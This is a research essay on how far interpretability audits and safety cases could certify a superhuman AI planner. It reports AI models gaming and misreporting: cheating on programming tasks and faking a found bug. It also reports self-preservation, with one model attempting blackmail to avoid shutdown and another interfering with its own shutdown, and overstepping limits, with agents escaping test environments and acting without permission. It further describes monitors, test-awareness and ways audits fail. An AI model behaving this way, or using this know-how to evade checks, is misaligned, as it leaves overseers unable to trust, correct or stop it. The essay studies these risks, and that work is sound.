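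In a talk on the same problem, Christiano argues that we would be much of the way to using powerful AI safely if we could solve it even for "straightforward" cases. In these, the model clearly has the relevant information, and people could easily understand it if the model reported it. Whether the country could replace a supplier is probably a straightforward case, but a goal that depended on a concept nobody has a name for would not be.

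### Concepts that people can learn

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside it for concepts that grandmasters lacked and tried to teach the grandmasters those concepts.

AlphaZero compares possible lines of play before it moves. The researchers recorded the network's activations along a line it preferred and a line it rejected. They then searched for directions that gave the preferred line higher scores than the rejected one, and treated each direction they found as a candidate concept.

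The researchers tested which candidates could be taught by using an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as a student. They trained it on positions that illustrated a candidate, then checked whether it played the full program's moves in other positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also discarded concepts that were already well represented in human games.

In the last stage, four grandmasters tried to solve a set of positions, then saw AlphaZero's choices for those positions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Their scores rose by 6 to 42 percentage points. Nobody explained the concepts in words, so the players had to work them out from the moves.

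Four players are too few to rule out practice or luck, especially for the smaller gains. Still, the study is the best evidence so far that people can learn something new from the internals of a superhuman system. We learn much less from it about the concepts that failed the test. Some were probably noise, but others may have been real concepts that a weaker player couldn't pick up, and an inspector should worry about those.

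Learning to use a concept is also easier than judging whether it is harmful. Suppose the planner has a concept that links contract lengths, railway routes and the training of engineers. With enough examples, officials might learn to recognise it, as the grandmasters did with chess concepts, but they still wouldn't know whether plans built on it leave the country dependent on the planner. The grandmasters had an easier task because they could compare their moves with those of a program known to be stronger, and everyone agreed on what counts as winning.

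### How much reasoning passes through words

Several auditing tools turn activations into words, so they work best if the planner reasons with concepts it could put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied how far models reason this way, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. "Global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, but the researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

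Their tool, the Jacobian lens, gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score. Leaving out some rescaling, the calculation is

scores = W J h

Here h is an activation. J is a table of numbers that estimates how a small change in h would change the model's final layer, at the same token or a later one, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The model uses the table W to turn its final layer into a score for each token. A high score means the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce that token at some point, even if it never does in this conversation.

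For example, the researchers gave Sonnet the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, replacements like this produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. *J-Space*, an explainer by an outside writer, reproduces a small example on an open model.

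The representations that the lens can read never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, and usually about 25 words were active at once. But much of the model's multi-step reasoning depended on these representations. In a test with 90 questions, the researchers split the model's representation of an unspoken concept into a part the lens could read and a remainder that held most of the variance. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as expected 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers kept the swap from altering the readable part. When they removed the most active words across many layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test hardly changed.

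This helps auditors, since designing a thirty-year programme presumably takes a lot of multi-step reasoning. The lens also revealed some hidden motives. In the model that puts chocolate into recipes, it showed "reward" and "bias" even when the prompt was a simple multiplication, but showed neither word in a comparison model. In a test where Sonnet could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but made 13 attempts in 180 runs after the researchers suppressed those words in its activations. It had behaved well partly because it suspected a test, though even then it refused on ethical grounds in most runs.

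However, well-practised behaviour can bypass these representations. In one experiment, Sonnet read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. It named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. In another experiment, it kept lines of text to the right width, yet the lens showed no numbers unless the researchers asked it how long a line was. If training had made the planner routinely give its own software control of the grid, the lens might not show that habit either.

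The lens can also miss a concept that has no single-token name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as two separate words. One of AlphaZero's concepts might appear as several seemingly unrelated words, or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens a useful addition to an audit, but they don't claim that it would be sufficient or that every sophisticated plan must pass through the representations it reads.

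A more capable planner might be easier to read. A network that does many tasks benefits from storing each result once, in a form all its parts can use, and this order also helps inspectors. Some findings fit this idea. When told to think about something while copying an unrelated sentence, larger models were generally more likely to show it in the lens. Exchanges like the one with the spider worked 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. But these models all come from one developer, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the pattern depends on size.

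A chess result points the other way. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play. The study compares layers of one network, so it doesn't show that stronger networks are harder to read than weaker ones. The deeper layers may even be very orderly, but in terms that people don't use, and an inspector would have to learn those terms to benefit from the order.

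### Who audits the auditors?

Even if every concept had a name, auditors would have too much to read. If the industrial programme and its drafts came to 10 million tokens, a natural language autoencoder that wrote 500 tokens about each one would produce 5 billion tokens for a single layer. Someone reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about 125 years to finish.

Enough copies of an AI agent could read all this in days. Anthropic built its auditing agents partly because audits already take so much of researchers' time that people may not keep up as development speeds up. The agents have helped audit Claude 4 models. One agent noticed that conversations with a model drifted towards what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state, which shows that agents can find things nobody planted. Better models should also make better auditors. Anthropic's agents sometimes lost track of long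 investigations in ways that a person wouldn't, and more capable agents might avoid this.

But the government would then have to trust the auditor. The auditor might share the planner's goal, particularly if the same company trained both on similar data, or the planner might mislead it. If another AI system checks the auditor, somebody has to check that system too, and so on for as long as each auditor is capable enough to need an audit of its own.

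The regress matters much more for clean audits than for alarms, because people can test an alarm themselves but have to trust the auditor when it reports finding nothing.

One way to end the regress is to use an auditor too weak to deceive people. It could still stop the planner at any point, rerun it with altered activations, and question several copies that have no way to coordinate their answers. But it might not understand what it found, just as the agent in *AuditBench* saw features for competitive programming and missed the cheating. It's also hard to say how weak the auditor would have to be. All 12 models that Li and colleagues studied could tell tests from real use better than chance, and an auditor with this ability could choose to behave well only when people were checking it.

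Developers could try to close the gap in ability with a chain of auditors, each vouching for one slightly more capable than itself. But the chance of an error would grow with each link. If each judgement in a ten-link chain had an independent 95% chance of being correct, all ten would be correct only about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>). For a 99% chance that all ten were correct, each would need to be about 99.9% reliable.

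Auditors from different developers would be less likely to share a goal or cover for one another. They could still have the same blind spots, because most language models learn from much the same text. People could check the auditors' honesty by including models with planted faults among the real cases. An auditor that withheld one finding in ten, at random, would have a 4% chance of reporting all of 30 planted faults. But an auditor that could recognise planted faults might report them all and withhold only what it found in the planner.

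Auditors could also start while the planner is still weak enough for people to judge its plans themselves. They would then compare each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, with the one before.

Gurnee and colleagues did a small version of this with a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks. They gave ordinary programming requests to several checkpoints and counted how often words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the lens. A model without this training showed essentially none. The words were already common after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before it was rewarded for any cheating. They became more common once it was rewarded for its programs, and less common after safety training that only partly fixed the problem. An auditor who checked the early checkpoint would have been warned before the model learned to cheat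 in practice. But Gurnee and colleagues chose the words knowing what kind of fault to expect.

Auditing from the start of training wouldn't rule out a goal that formed late. A planner that can't yet work out who will control a national grid is unlikely to have any preference about it. By the time it can, it may be too capable for people to check. A goal could also grow so slowly that no checkpoint looked very different from the one before.

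### When developers reward clean readings

If an audit finds a hidden goal, the developers will probably retrain the planner and audit it again. Consider 100 planners that have a hidden goal and have failed an audit. Suppose that each round of retraining has a 20% chance of removing the goal, and that the audit detects 58% of planners with a hidden goal and wrongly flags 5% of those without one. After one round, 20 planners have lost the goal and 80 still have it, but the audit passes about 34 of those 80. If the developers keep retraining the planners that fail, all 100 will eventually pass, and about 63 of them will still have a hidden goal.

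This calculation assumes that the audit stays equally sensitive, but retraining could make the surviving goals harder to read. Rewarding clean readings could remove a goal, or it could weaken the goal's effect on the reading, which would make the reading less useful. The reward is the same in both cases. Experiments support the concern that this kind of training can make readings less reliable.

Choosing between finished planners creates much less pressure than training does. Picking the cleanest of 1,000 planners applies at most about 10 bits of selection, because 2<sup>10</sup> is roughly 1,000, whereas training adjusts the weights over a huge number of steps. But if developers spend years keeping the training recipes that produce clean audits and dropping the others, the effects will add up in later planners, even if nobody ever uses a reading as a reward.

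Training that changes a reading doesn't always make it misleading. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write honest, principled reflections whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for them, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model reported on an earlier search for software bugs in which an agent had found no bugs and faked one. The average dishonesty of its reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" also became more common in the lens. When the researchers suppressed words related to ethics and reflection, dishonesty rose again to 0.22.

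In this case, the better reading reflected a real change in behaviour. The result was weaker in a second test, where training reduced a deception score from 0.38 to 0.05 and suppressing the words raised it only to 0.23. Part of the improvement therefore came from something the chosen words didn't capture. The researchers could check that the reading and the behaviour had changed together, but inspectors of the industrial planner mostly couldn't do this.

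Developers could protect at least one auditing method by keeping its results out of training and model selection, and using it only on the finished planner. They would also have to keep descriptions of it out of the training data, so the planner couldn't learn how it works. If the method found signs of a hidden goal, they could abandon the planner, which might have cost billions to train. If they retrained it instead, they would need to audit it again with another method whose results hadn't influenced its training.

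## Could any internal finding justify approving a plan nobody can check?

Suppose the developers kept one auditing method out of training, used it on the finished industrial planner and found nothing wrong. The minister who has to sign the programme would want to know how much this result is worth, and whether inspectors could bring her anything better. These are the main candidates, from strongest to weakest:

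| Finding | What it would show | What would stay open | How near it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full mechanistic account of the planner | Every goal that the weights hold, including ones nobody suspected | How the planner's habits play out in a real economy | Possible for single circuits and tiny networks |
| A goal that inspectors can exchange, with the effect they predicted | That this goal drives the planner's choices | Whether other goals or habits drive them too | Partly done in an agent that solves mazes |
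| A trace of why the planner chose this plan's steps | The reasons behind one plan | Whether the trace is complete and the reasons are good | Partly possible for short answers and lines of verse |
| A clean audit of known sensitivity | That goals like those used to test the audit are unlikely | Goals of other kinds | Audits exist, but nobody knows their sensitivity |
| Monitors that stayed silent | That no pattern they can detect appeared | Everything they can't detect | Already in use |

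### From a full account to a silent monitor

A full mechanistic account would be something like the planner's source code. Programmers write ordinary software in a readable language and then convert it into machine instructions, but training produces a network's weights directly, so no readable version ever existed. Olah describes interpretability as an attempt to produce one from the weights. He expects this to be harder for any interesting network than reconstructing the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, would be for someone who knew nothing about it.

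Researchers have understood small parts of some neural networks well enough to rebuild them. Olah and his colleagues, for example, rewrote the curve detectors in one image-recognition network from scratch. Language models are harder to understand. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie notes that a well-known study of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, explained why the model finished a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it was considering those two names. In another study, researchers revised their explanation of one simple behaviour in a two-layer model four times, and could then recover 86% of the model's performance.

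A complete account of the planner would expose any goal in its weights, but not tendencies that depend on materials outside the network, such as the ministry files and supplier catalogues it reads. Inspectors would need those materials too. Segerie also thinks that a readable program with GPT-4's abilities would be dangerous in itself, because people or machines could improve it in many new ways.

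Inspectors could learn a lot with less work if they could find and replace the planner's goal. They might change it from cheap steel to full employment, predict how the programme should change, and find that it changed as predicted. Segerie rejects most arguments for interpretability but calls this approach promising because nobody would have to understand the whole model. It would also help inspectors look for habits that don't come from the goal. If they tried ten different goals and the planner put its own software in charge of the grid every time, they would have good reason to investigate.

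Even if exchanging a planner's goal changes its plans as expected, the old goal may still be there. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda describes a study in which researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seemed thorough, because the model gave train directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. But later work found odd side effects. If a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model would answer "Rome". Nanda compares this to leaving a database's record for Paris in place and drowning it out with ten new records for Rome. A planner with an exchanged goal might likewise write employment programmes while its old goal was only suppressed. Nanda warns that it's much easier to break this kind of suppression than to recreate something that is really gone.

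The strength of a clean audit as evidence would depend on the audit's sensitivity, which researchers can so far estimate only with planted goals. A monitor that raises no alerts provides weaker evidence, but developers can collect it today. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI runs classifiers on a model's activations at every token the model produces. When a classifier flags something worrying, automated investigators examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

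These investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive acts and attempts to bypass safeguards. The industrial planner could write its entire programme without doing any of these. It would only have to specify the same control software in enough lines of a purchasing schedule.

A monitor would also raise no alarm if the planner had a hidden goal but no reason to think about it yet. Segerie quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who compares such a model to a factory-cleaning robot that has no need to plan what it would do in a jungle. A model that has never had the chance to seize power likewise has no need to plan for it, but might still take the chance if one came.

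### Explaining one plan instead of certifying the planner

An audit of the planner has to support a claim about every situation the planner could meet. The government is signing only one programme, so it might settle for knowing why the planner wrote that one, which is much less to establish. An audit can miss a goal with a rare trigger because nobody runs the right input. But if the trigger affected this programme, it did so while the planner was writing it, and developers can save the activations from that run.

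Inspectors could search those activations with activation patching, as researchers did with the chess network. They would run the planner on two descriptions of the country that differ in a single fact, such as whether a rival firm sells equally reliable control software, and copy parts of the activations from one run into the other. If copying one part switched a steelworks from the planner's software to the rival's, they would have found where the planner takes the rival into account. If the planner chose its own software in both runs and nothing they copied changed that, reliability probably wasn't the reason for its choice.

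The easiest trace to get is the planner's own written reasoning. Nanda finds it remarkably convenient that current models reason in English, but he warns that developers could easily lose this advantage. The written reasoning isn't always accurate. In a study he worked on, researchers asked models questions such as whether magnesium or aluminium has the bigger atomic number, then reversed the order of the two names. The models sometimes gave contradictory answers, supporting each with carefully chosen facts and never mentioning the order.

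Nanda thinks perfect accuracy is too strict a requirement. He would rather ask whether a model could carry out a difficult scheme without writing any of it down. Arranging a country's dependence over thirty years is difficult enough that the planner would probably need notes, which would help the inspectors. That advantage may shrink, however. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

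Inspectors might also find a reason that they can't understand at first. Some detectors in image networks puzzled Olah's team until the researchers noticed that each one responds to fine detail on one side and little detail on the other. This pattern is common at the edges of objects, such as where a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. Olah now considers these detectors very simple. Yudkowsky is much less hopeful about advanced systems, which he argues won't think in human terms. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero show that people can learn some of a stronger system's concepts, but nobody knows what share of a planner's reasons people could learn.

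Even a reason stated in plain words may be impossible to judge. The trace might show that the planner chose a port for a steelworks because it expects a new railway to make long contracts cheaper there in year 14. Inspectors could confirm that the planner expects this, but they couldn't tell whether the forecast is right.

Tracing every decision would also take a lot of work. If each of the 400 plants involved 50 decisions, inspectors would have 20,000 to trace, which would take one person about ten years at an hour each. They could trace a random sample instead. If the hidden goal had determined 40 of the decisions, a sample of 500 would have about a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 1,500 about a 96% chance. But inspectors would still have to recognise that decision as suspicious. A planner with the hidden goal of controlling the grid could have a good engineering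 reason for each of the 40 and use that goal only to choose between equally good options.

Tracing the final choice also wouldn't reveal a habit that had shaped every draft. Inspectors would have to trace where the drafts came from, which brings them back towards auditing the whole system.

The same problem arises if the government keeps using the planner. Over thirty years there will be recessions, new technologies and perhaps a war, and the government will want the planner to revise its programme. A trace made before the government first signed the plan would not cover a revision in year eight. The government could ask for a new trace each time, but by then it might find it very hard to refuse the plan.

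### Where the finding would sit in a safety case

No sensible government would approve a plan based on one finding. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends a tool from aviation and nuclear power called a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument must be defensible. Writing it out makes people state which evidence supports which step, so a critic can see where the whole argument would fail.

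*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that developers could make: that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

Most of these are unavailable for the industrial planner. A system that can reorganise a country's economy can also wreck it, and AI advisers would themselves need checking. Control measures are more promising. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it relies heavily on security and sandboxes. The company trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

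But a sandbox can't contain the industrial programme. Even without network access, the planner could do all its damage through the plan that officials follow for thirty years. OpenAI expects alignment to matter more as models gain broader access. The government would therefore need the argument that the planner is trustworthy, which is the hardest of the four to support.

OpenAI set out its ideas for safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026, after several incidents in which its agents broke out of their test environments. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is training by reward, the stage where models learn to complete long tasks. OpenAI describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous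 as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The technical part of the proposal covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would look for flawed tasks that reward cheating, and would track whether models recognise tests. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that automated graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its reasoning from monitors. It also notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training. They don't cover the decision to use a finished model, let alone to carry out its plan.

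Some of the procedures would still suit a government. According to 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), someone outside the group making the safety case has to write a dissenting report that identifies flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk. Senior reviewers then examine the case, and any one of them can veto the run. In the planner's case, a good dissenter would ask whether the inspectors' tools would have shown the same thing if the planner did have a hidden goal. If so, the results would be no evidence that it doesn't have one.

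Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), welcomes the proposal as far better than current practice, but he doesn't think carrying out every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about the habit of enumerating risks. That worry is fair in the planner's case, because a list of remaining risks can include only those its writers have thought of.

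A more pointed set of claims comes from Apollo Research, which began a four-month assessment at OpenAI in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz reports the four claims that Apollo will assess. They concern subversion, meaning that a model secretly works against its developers' intentions:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
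3. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
4. Investigators could detect the reasoning behind it.

A government could adapt these claims to the industrial planner, but its case would then depend largely on whether investigators could detect the reasoning. If they couldn't, a planner with a hidden goal could pass every test and behave well in every earlier job, so those records would be weak evidence that it had no hidden goal. Checking the training rewards doesn't depend on detection in the same way, but reviewers can easily miss something. For example, if the planner had practised in simulations where its own software happened to be the cheapest, training could have taught it to prefer that software without anyone intending this.

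To justify approving a plan nobody can check, internal evidence would have to show that the inspectors would have noticed if the planner had reasoned its way towards an unauthorised aim, even if it did so in unfamiliar concepts, in activations rather than words, or out of habit. Anthropic assumes a similar situation in its published sketches of safety cases for more dangerous models. The developers in these sketches can't rule out that their model could cause a catastrophe, or that it could deliberately fail tests and undermine monitoring. They may have some indirect evidence that the model isn't deceptive, but they have no simple way to show that it isn't.

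How strong the step has to be depends on what is at stake. Let G be the benefit of a good programme compared with having no programme, L the loss from one that serves a hidden goal, and p the probability of a hidden goal after all the evidence is in. Signing is worthwhile on average only if

(1 − p)G > pL, which means p/(1 − p) < G/L

If a hidden goal would cause a loss 100 times the plan's benefit, approval is justified only if the odds of a hidden goal are below 1 to 100. Starting from a 10% chance of a hidden goal and an audit with a 5% false-alarm rate, the audit needs a sensitivity of about 91.5%, by the earlier formula for clean audits. Researchers could support that figure by detecting all of 34 independent planted goals. If the loss would be 10,000 times the benefit, the required sensitivity is about 99.91%, and they would need to detect all of about 3,500. In both cases, the planted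 goals would have to resemble real ones.

The government could make the inspectors' task easier by reducing L. It could require that several firms be able to run the control system at every plant, and build the first forty plants before committing to the rest. A planner with the goal of making the country depend on its software would then have much less opportunity to make that happen. The country would give up some steel by taking these precautions, and they would protect it only from harms somebody had foreseen.

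### What researchers expect interpretability to deliver

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is among the most prominent optimists. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he argues that people cannot stop AI's progress but can steer it. VentureBeat quotes his goal for Anthropic, that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* also cites his estimate that reliably understanding models' internals could take five to ten years.

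Reaching Amodei's goal would be a huge improvement, but it covers only "most" problems, so a method that found 95% of hidden goals could reasonably claim to have met it. That would be enough for the minister if the harm from a bad programme would be 100 times the benefit of a good one, but far from enough if it would be 10,000 times the benefit. A superhuman planner might also arrive before the methods do. InfoCom reports that in late November 2026 Amodei presented legislative proposals on how fast companies develop the most advanced systems. Slower development would give interpretability more time to catch up.

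Olah's hope is more ambitious and more tentative. He objects to people who treat interpretability as either trivial or impossible, when it may be "merely very hard". Biology is difficult, but nobody concludes that cells are impossible to understand. He thinks his field has huge advantages over neuroscience because researchers can record every activation, know the strength of every connection, and rerun the same network as often as they like. In 2023 he was fairly optimistic that AI assistance and regular structure would let the methods work on large models, but much more worried about superposition.

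Nanda agrees that the access is an enormous advantage, but he no longer expects it to lead to deep and reliable understanding in time. Wiblin summarises the change as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda thinks finding deceptive models with medium reliability would be "incredibly helpful". He doesn't think people should expect certainty from any area of safety research, and would combine several imperfect safeguards whose weaknesses don't overlap.

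This is sensible advice for a company that runs millions of conversations a day. If one safeguard misses a deceptive answer, another may catch the next one, and the company can correct the model. The advice helps the minister less, because she makes one large decision and may not learn for twenty years whether it was a mistake. Nanda's position suggests that she should demand a plan that people can correct along the way, and use interpretability as one of several reasons to trust it.

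Segerie doubts that interpretability would add much even then. He argues that a feature isn't good or bad in itself, just as you learn little about whether something is dangerous from knowing which atoms it contains. He also thinks researchers usually notice a new behaviour first and explain its internals afterwards. If a company announced that it had discovered deception in a model, he would expect the discovery to have come mainly from prompting the model.

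Events in 2026 partly support Segerie's prediction. OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it did badly on alignment tests. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes pushed ahead without asking permission. The report attributes these findings to behavioural tests and doesn't mention the model's internals. But Anthropic's audits have since shown that a model's internals can reveal things its written output doesn't, such as an unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. Segerie made his prediction in 2023, before the tools used in those audits existed, and it now looks too sweeping.

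Yudkowsky's objection to judging features one at a time has held up better, and Elhage and colleagues had already made much the same point about a feature for deception. Segerie admits that he has tried to answer Yudkowsky's objections and mostly failed. Yudkowsky also warns that training a system against what inspectors can read also trains it to be unreadable, which is one reason to keep some auditing methods out of training. Keeping them out wouldn't answer his further point that the world is too complicated for people to predict the results of an AI system's actions.

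Hubinger puts more emphasis on understanding how training produces a model's goals. Segerie reports that Hubinger divides transparency methods into eight levels, and that only the top two offer some way to deal with deceptive models. In 2023, Segerie judged that the field had reached level two. If a finished model can have a hidden goal without thinking about it, as in the cleaning robot example, it makes sense to look for the conditions under which such goals form.

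Segerie lists four conditions that researchers generally regard as prerequisites for this kind of deception: the model pursues goals, cares about results beyond the current task, understands what its trainers want, and knows its own situation. Developers could watch for these during training and stop when all four appear. This might work well for a chatbot, but a superhuman planner would meet the conditions almost by design, because it has to pursue a goal over thirty years, understand what the government wants, and know how its advice will be used. Developers would need a more detailed account of training that distinguishes useful planning from hidden aims, and no such account exists.

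Recent practice is closest to Nanda's view. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is another of the four outside groups that OpenAI brought in during November 2026. According to Mowshowitz, its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's staff, who will use the results to improve safety. This work uses interpretability to find and fix faults, which doesn't require showing that none remain.

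### A planner with nothing to hide can still be wrong

Even a perfect proof that the planner has no hidden goal wouldn't show that its plan is good. The planner might be mistaken about something nobody can check, such as how fast demand for steel will grow. Or it might pursue exactly the goal it was given, but the people who wrote that goal left something out.

Nanda's team investigated behaviour that could easily be mistaken for a sign of a hidden goal. A model had ten maths problems to solve and learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It interfered with the shutdown, despite instructions to allow it. Some observers might have seen this as a desire to survive. A team member read the model's reasoning and found that the model was trying to complete its task, and sometimes suspected that the shutdown was a puzzle it was meant to solve.

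The team tested this explanation by changing the instructions. The model stopped resisting when they told it that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing its task. It also allowed the shutdown when they asked it to and said they would delete it and replace it with a better model once it was done. The model had resisted because its users gave it two instructions without making clear which came first, not because it had a secret aim.

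The industrial planner could also make the country dependent on its software without having a hidden goal. If the government asked for the cheapest possible steel and didn't specify that other firms should be able to run the grid, the planner's own software might simply be the cheapest choice. The inspectors would correctly report that the planner had no hidden goal, but in year twenty-five the country would be just as dependent on the software as if it had one.

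Some made-up numbers show how much this limits the value of a perfect audit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the planner has a hidden goal, a 5% chance that it makes a ruinous mistake, and a 10% chance that the government's instructions leave out something vital. If these are independent and any of them would ruin the programme, the total risk is

1 − (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 23%

Ruling out the hidden goal completely would reduce this to 14.5%.

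In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, warned that even a system built to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding (reported in News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and raise them as safeguards improve and people's own abilities grow. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Under a rule like this, a government might have to accept a less ambitious programme from a planner whose work people could still follow.

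Explaining the plan has an advantage here over certifying the planner, because officials could correct some problems without knowing anything about the planner's deeper aims. A trace might show that the planner relied on a forty-year-old ore survey, or that it gave no weight to whether other firms could run the grid. Officials could then supply a newer survey or rewrite the goal, and ask for another plan.
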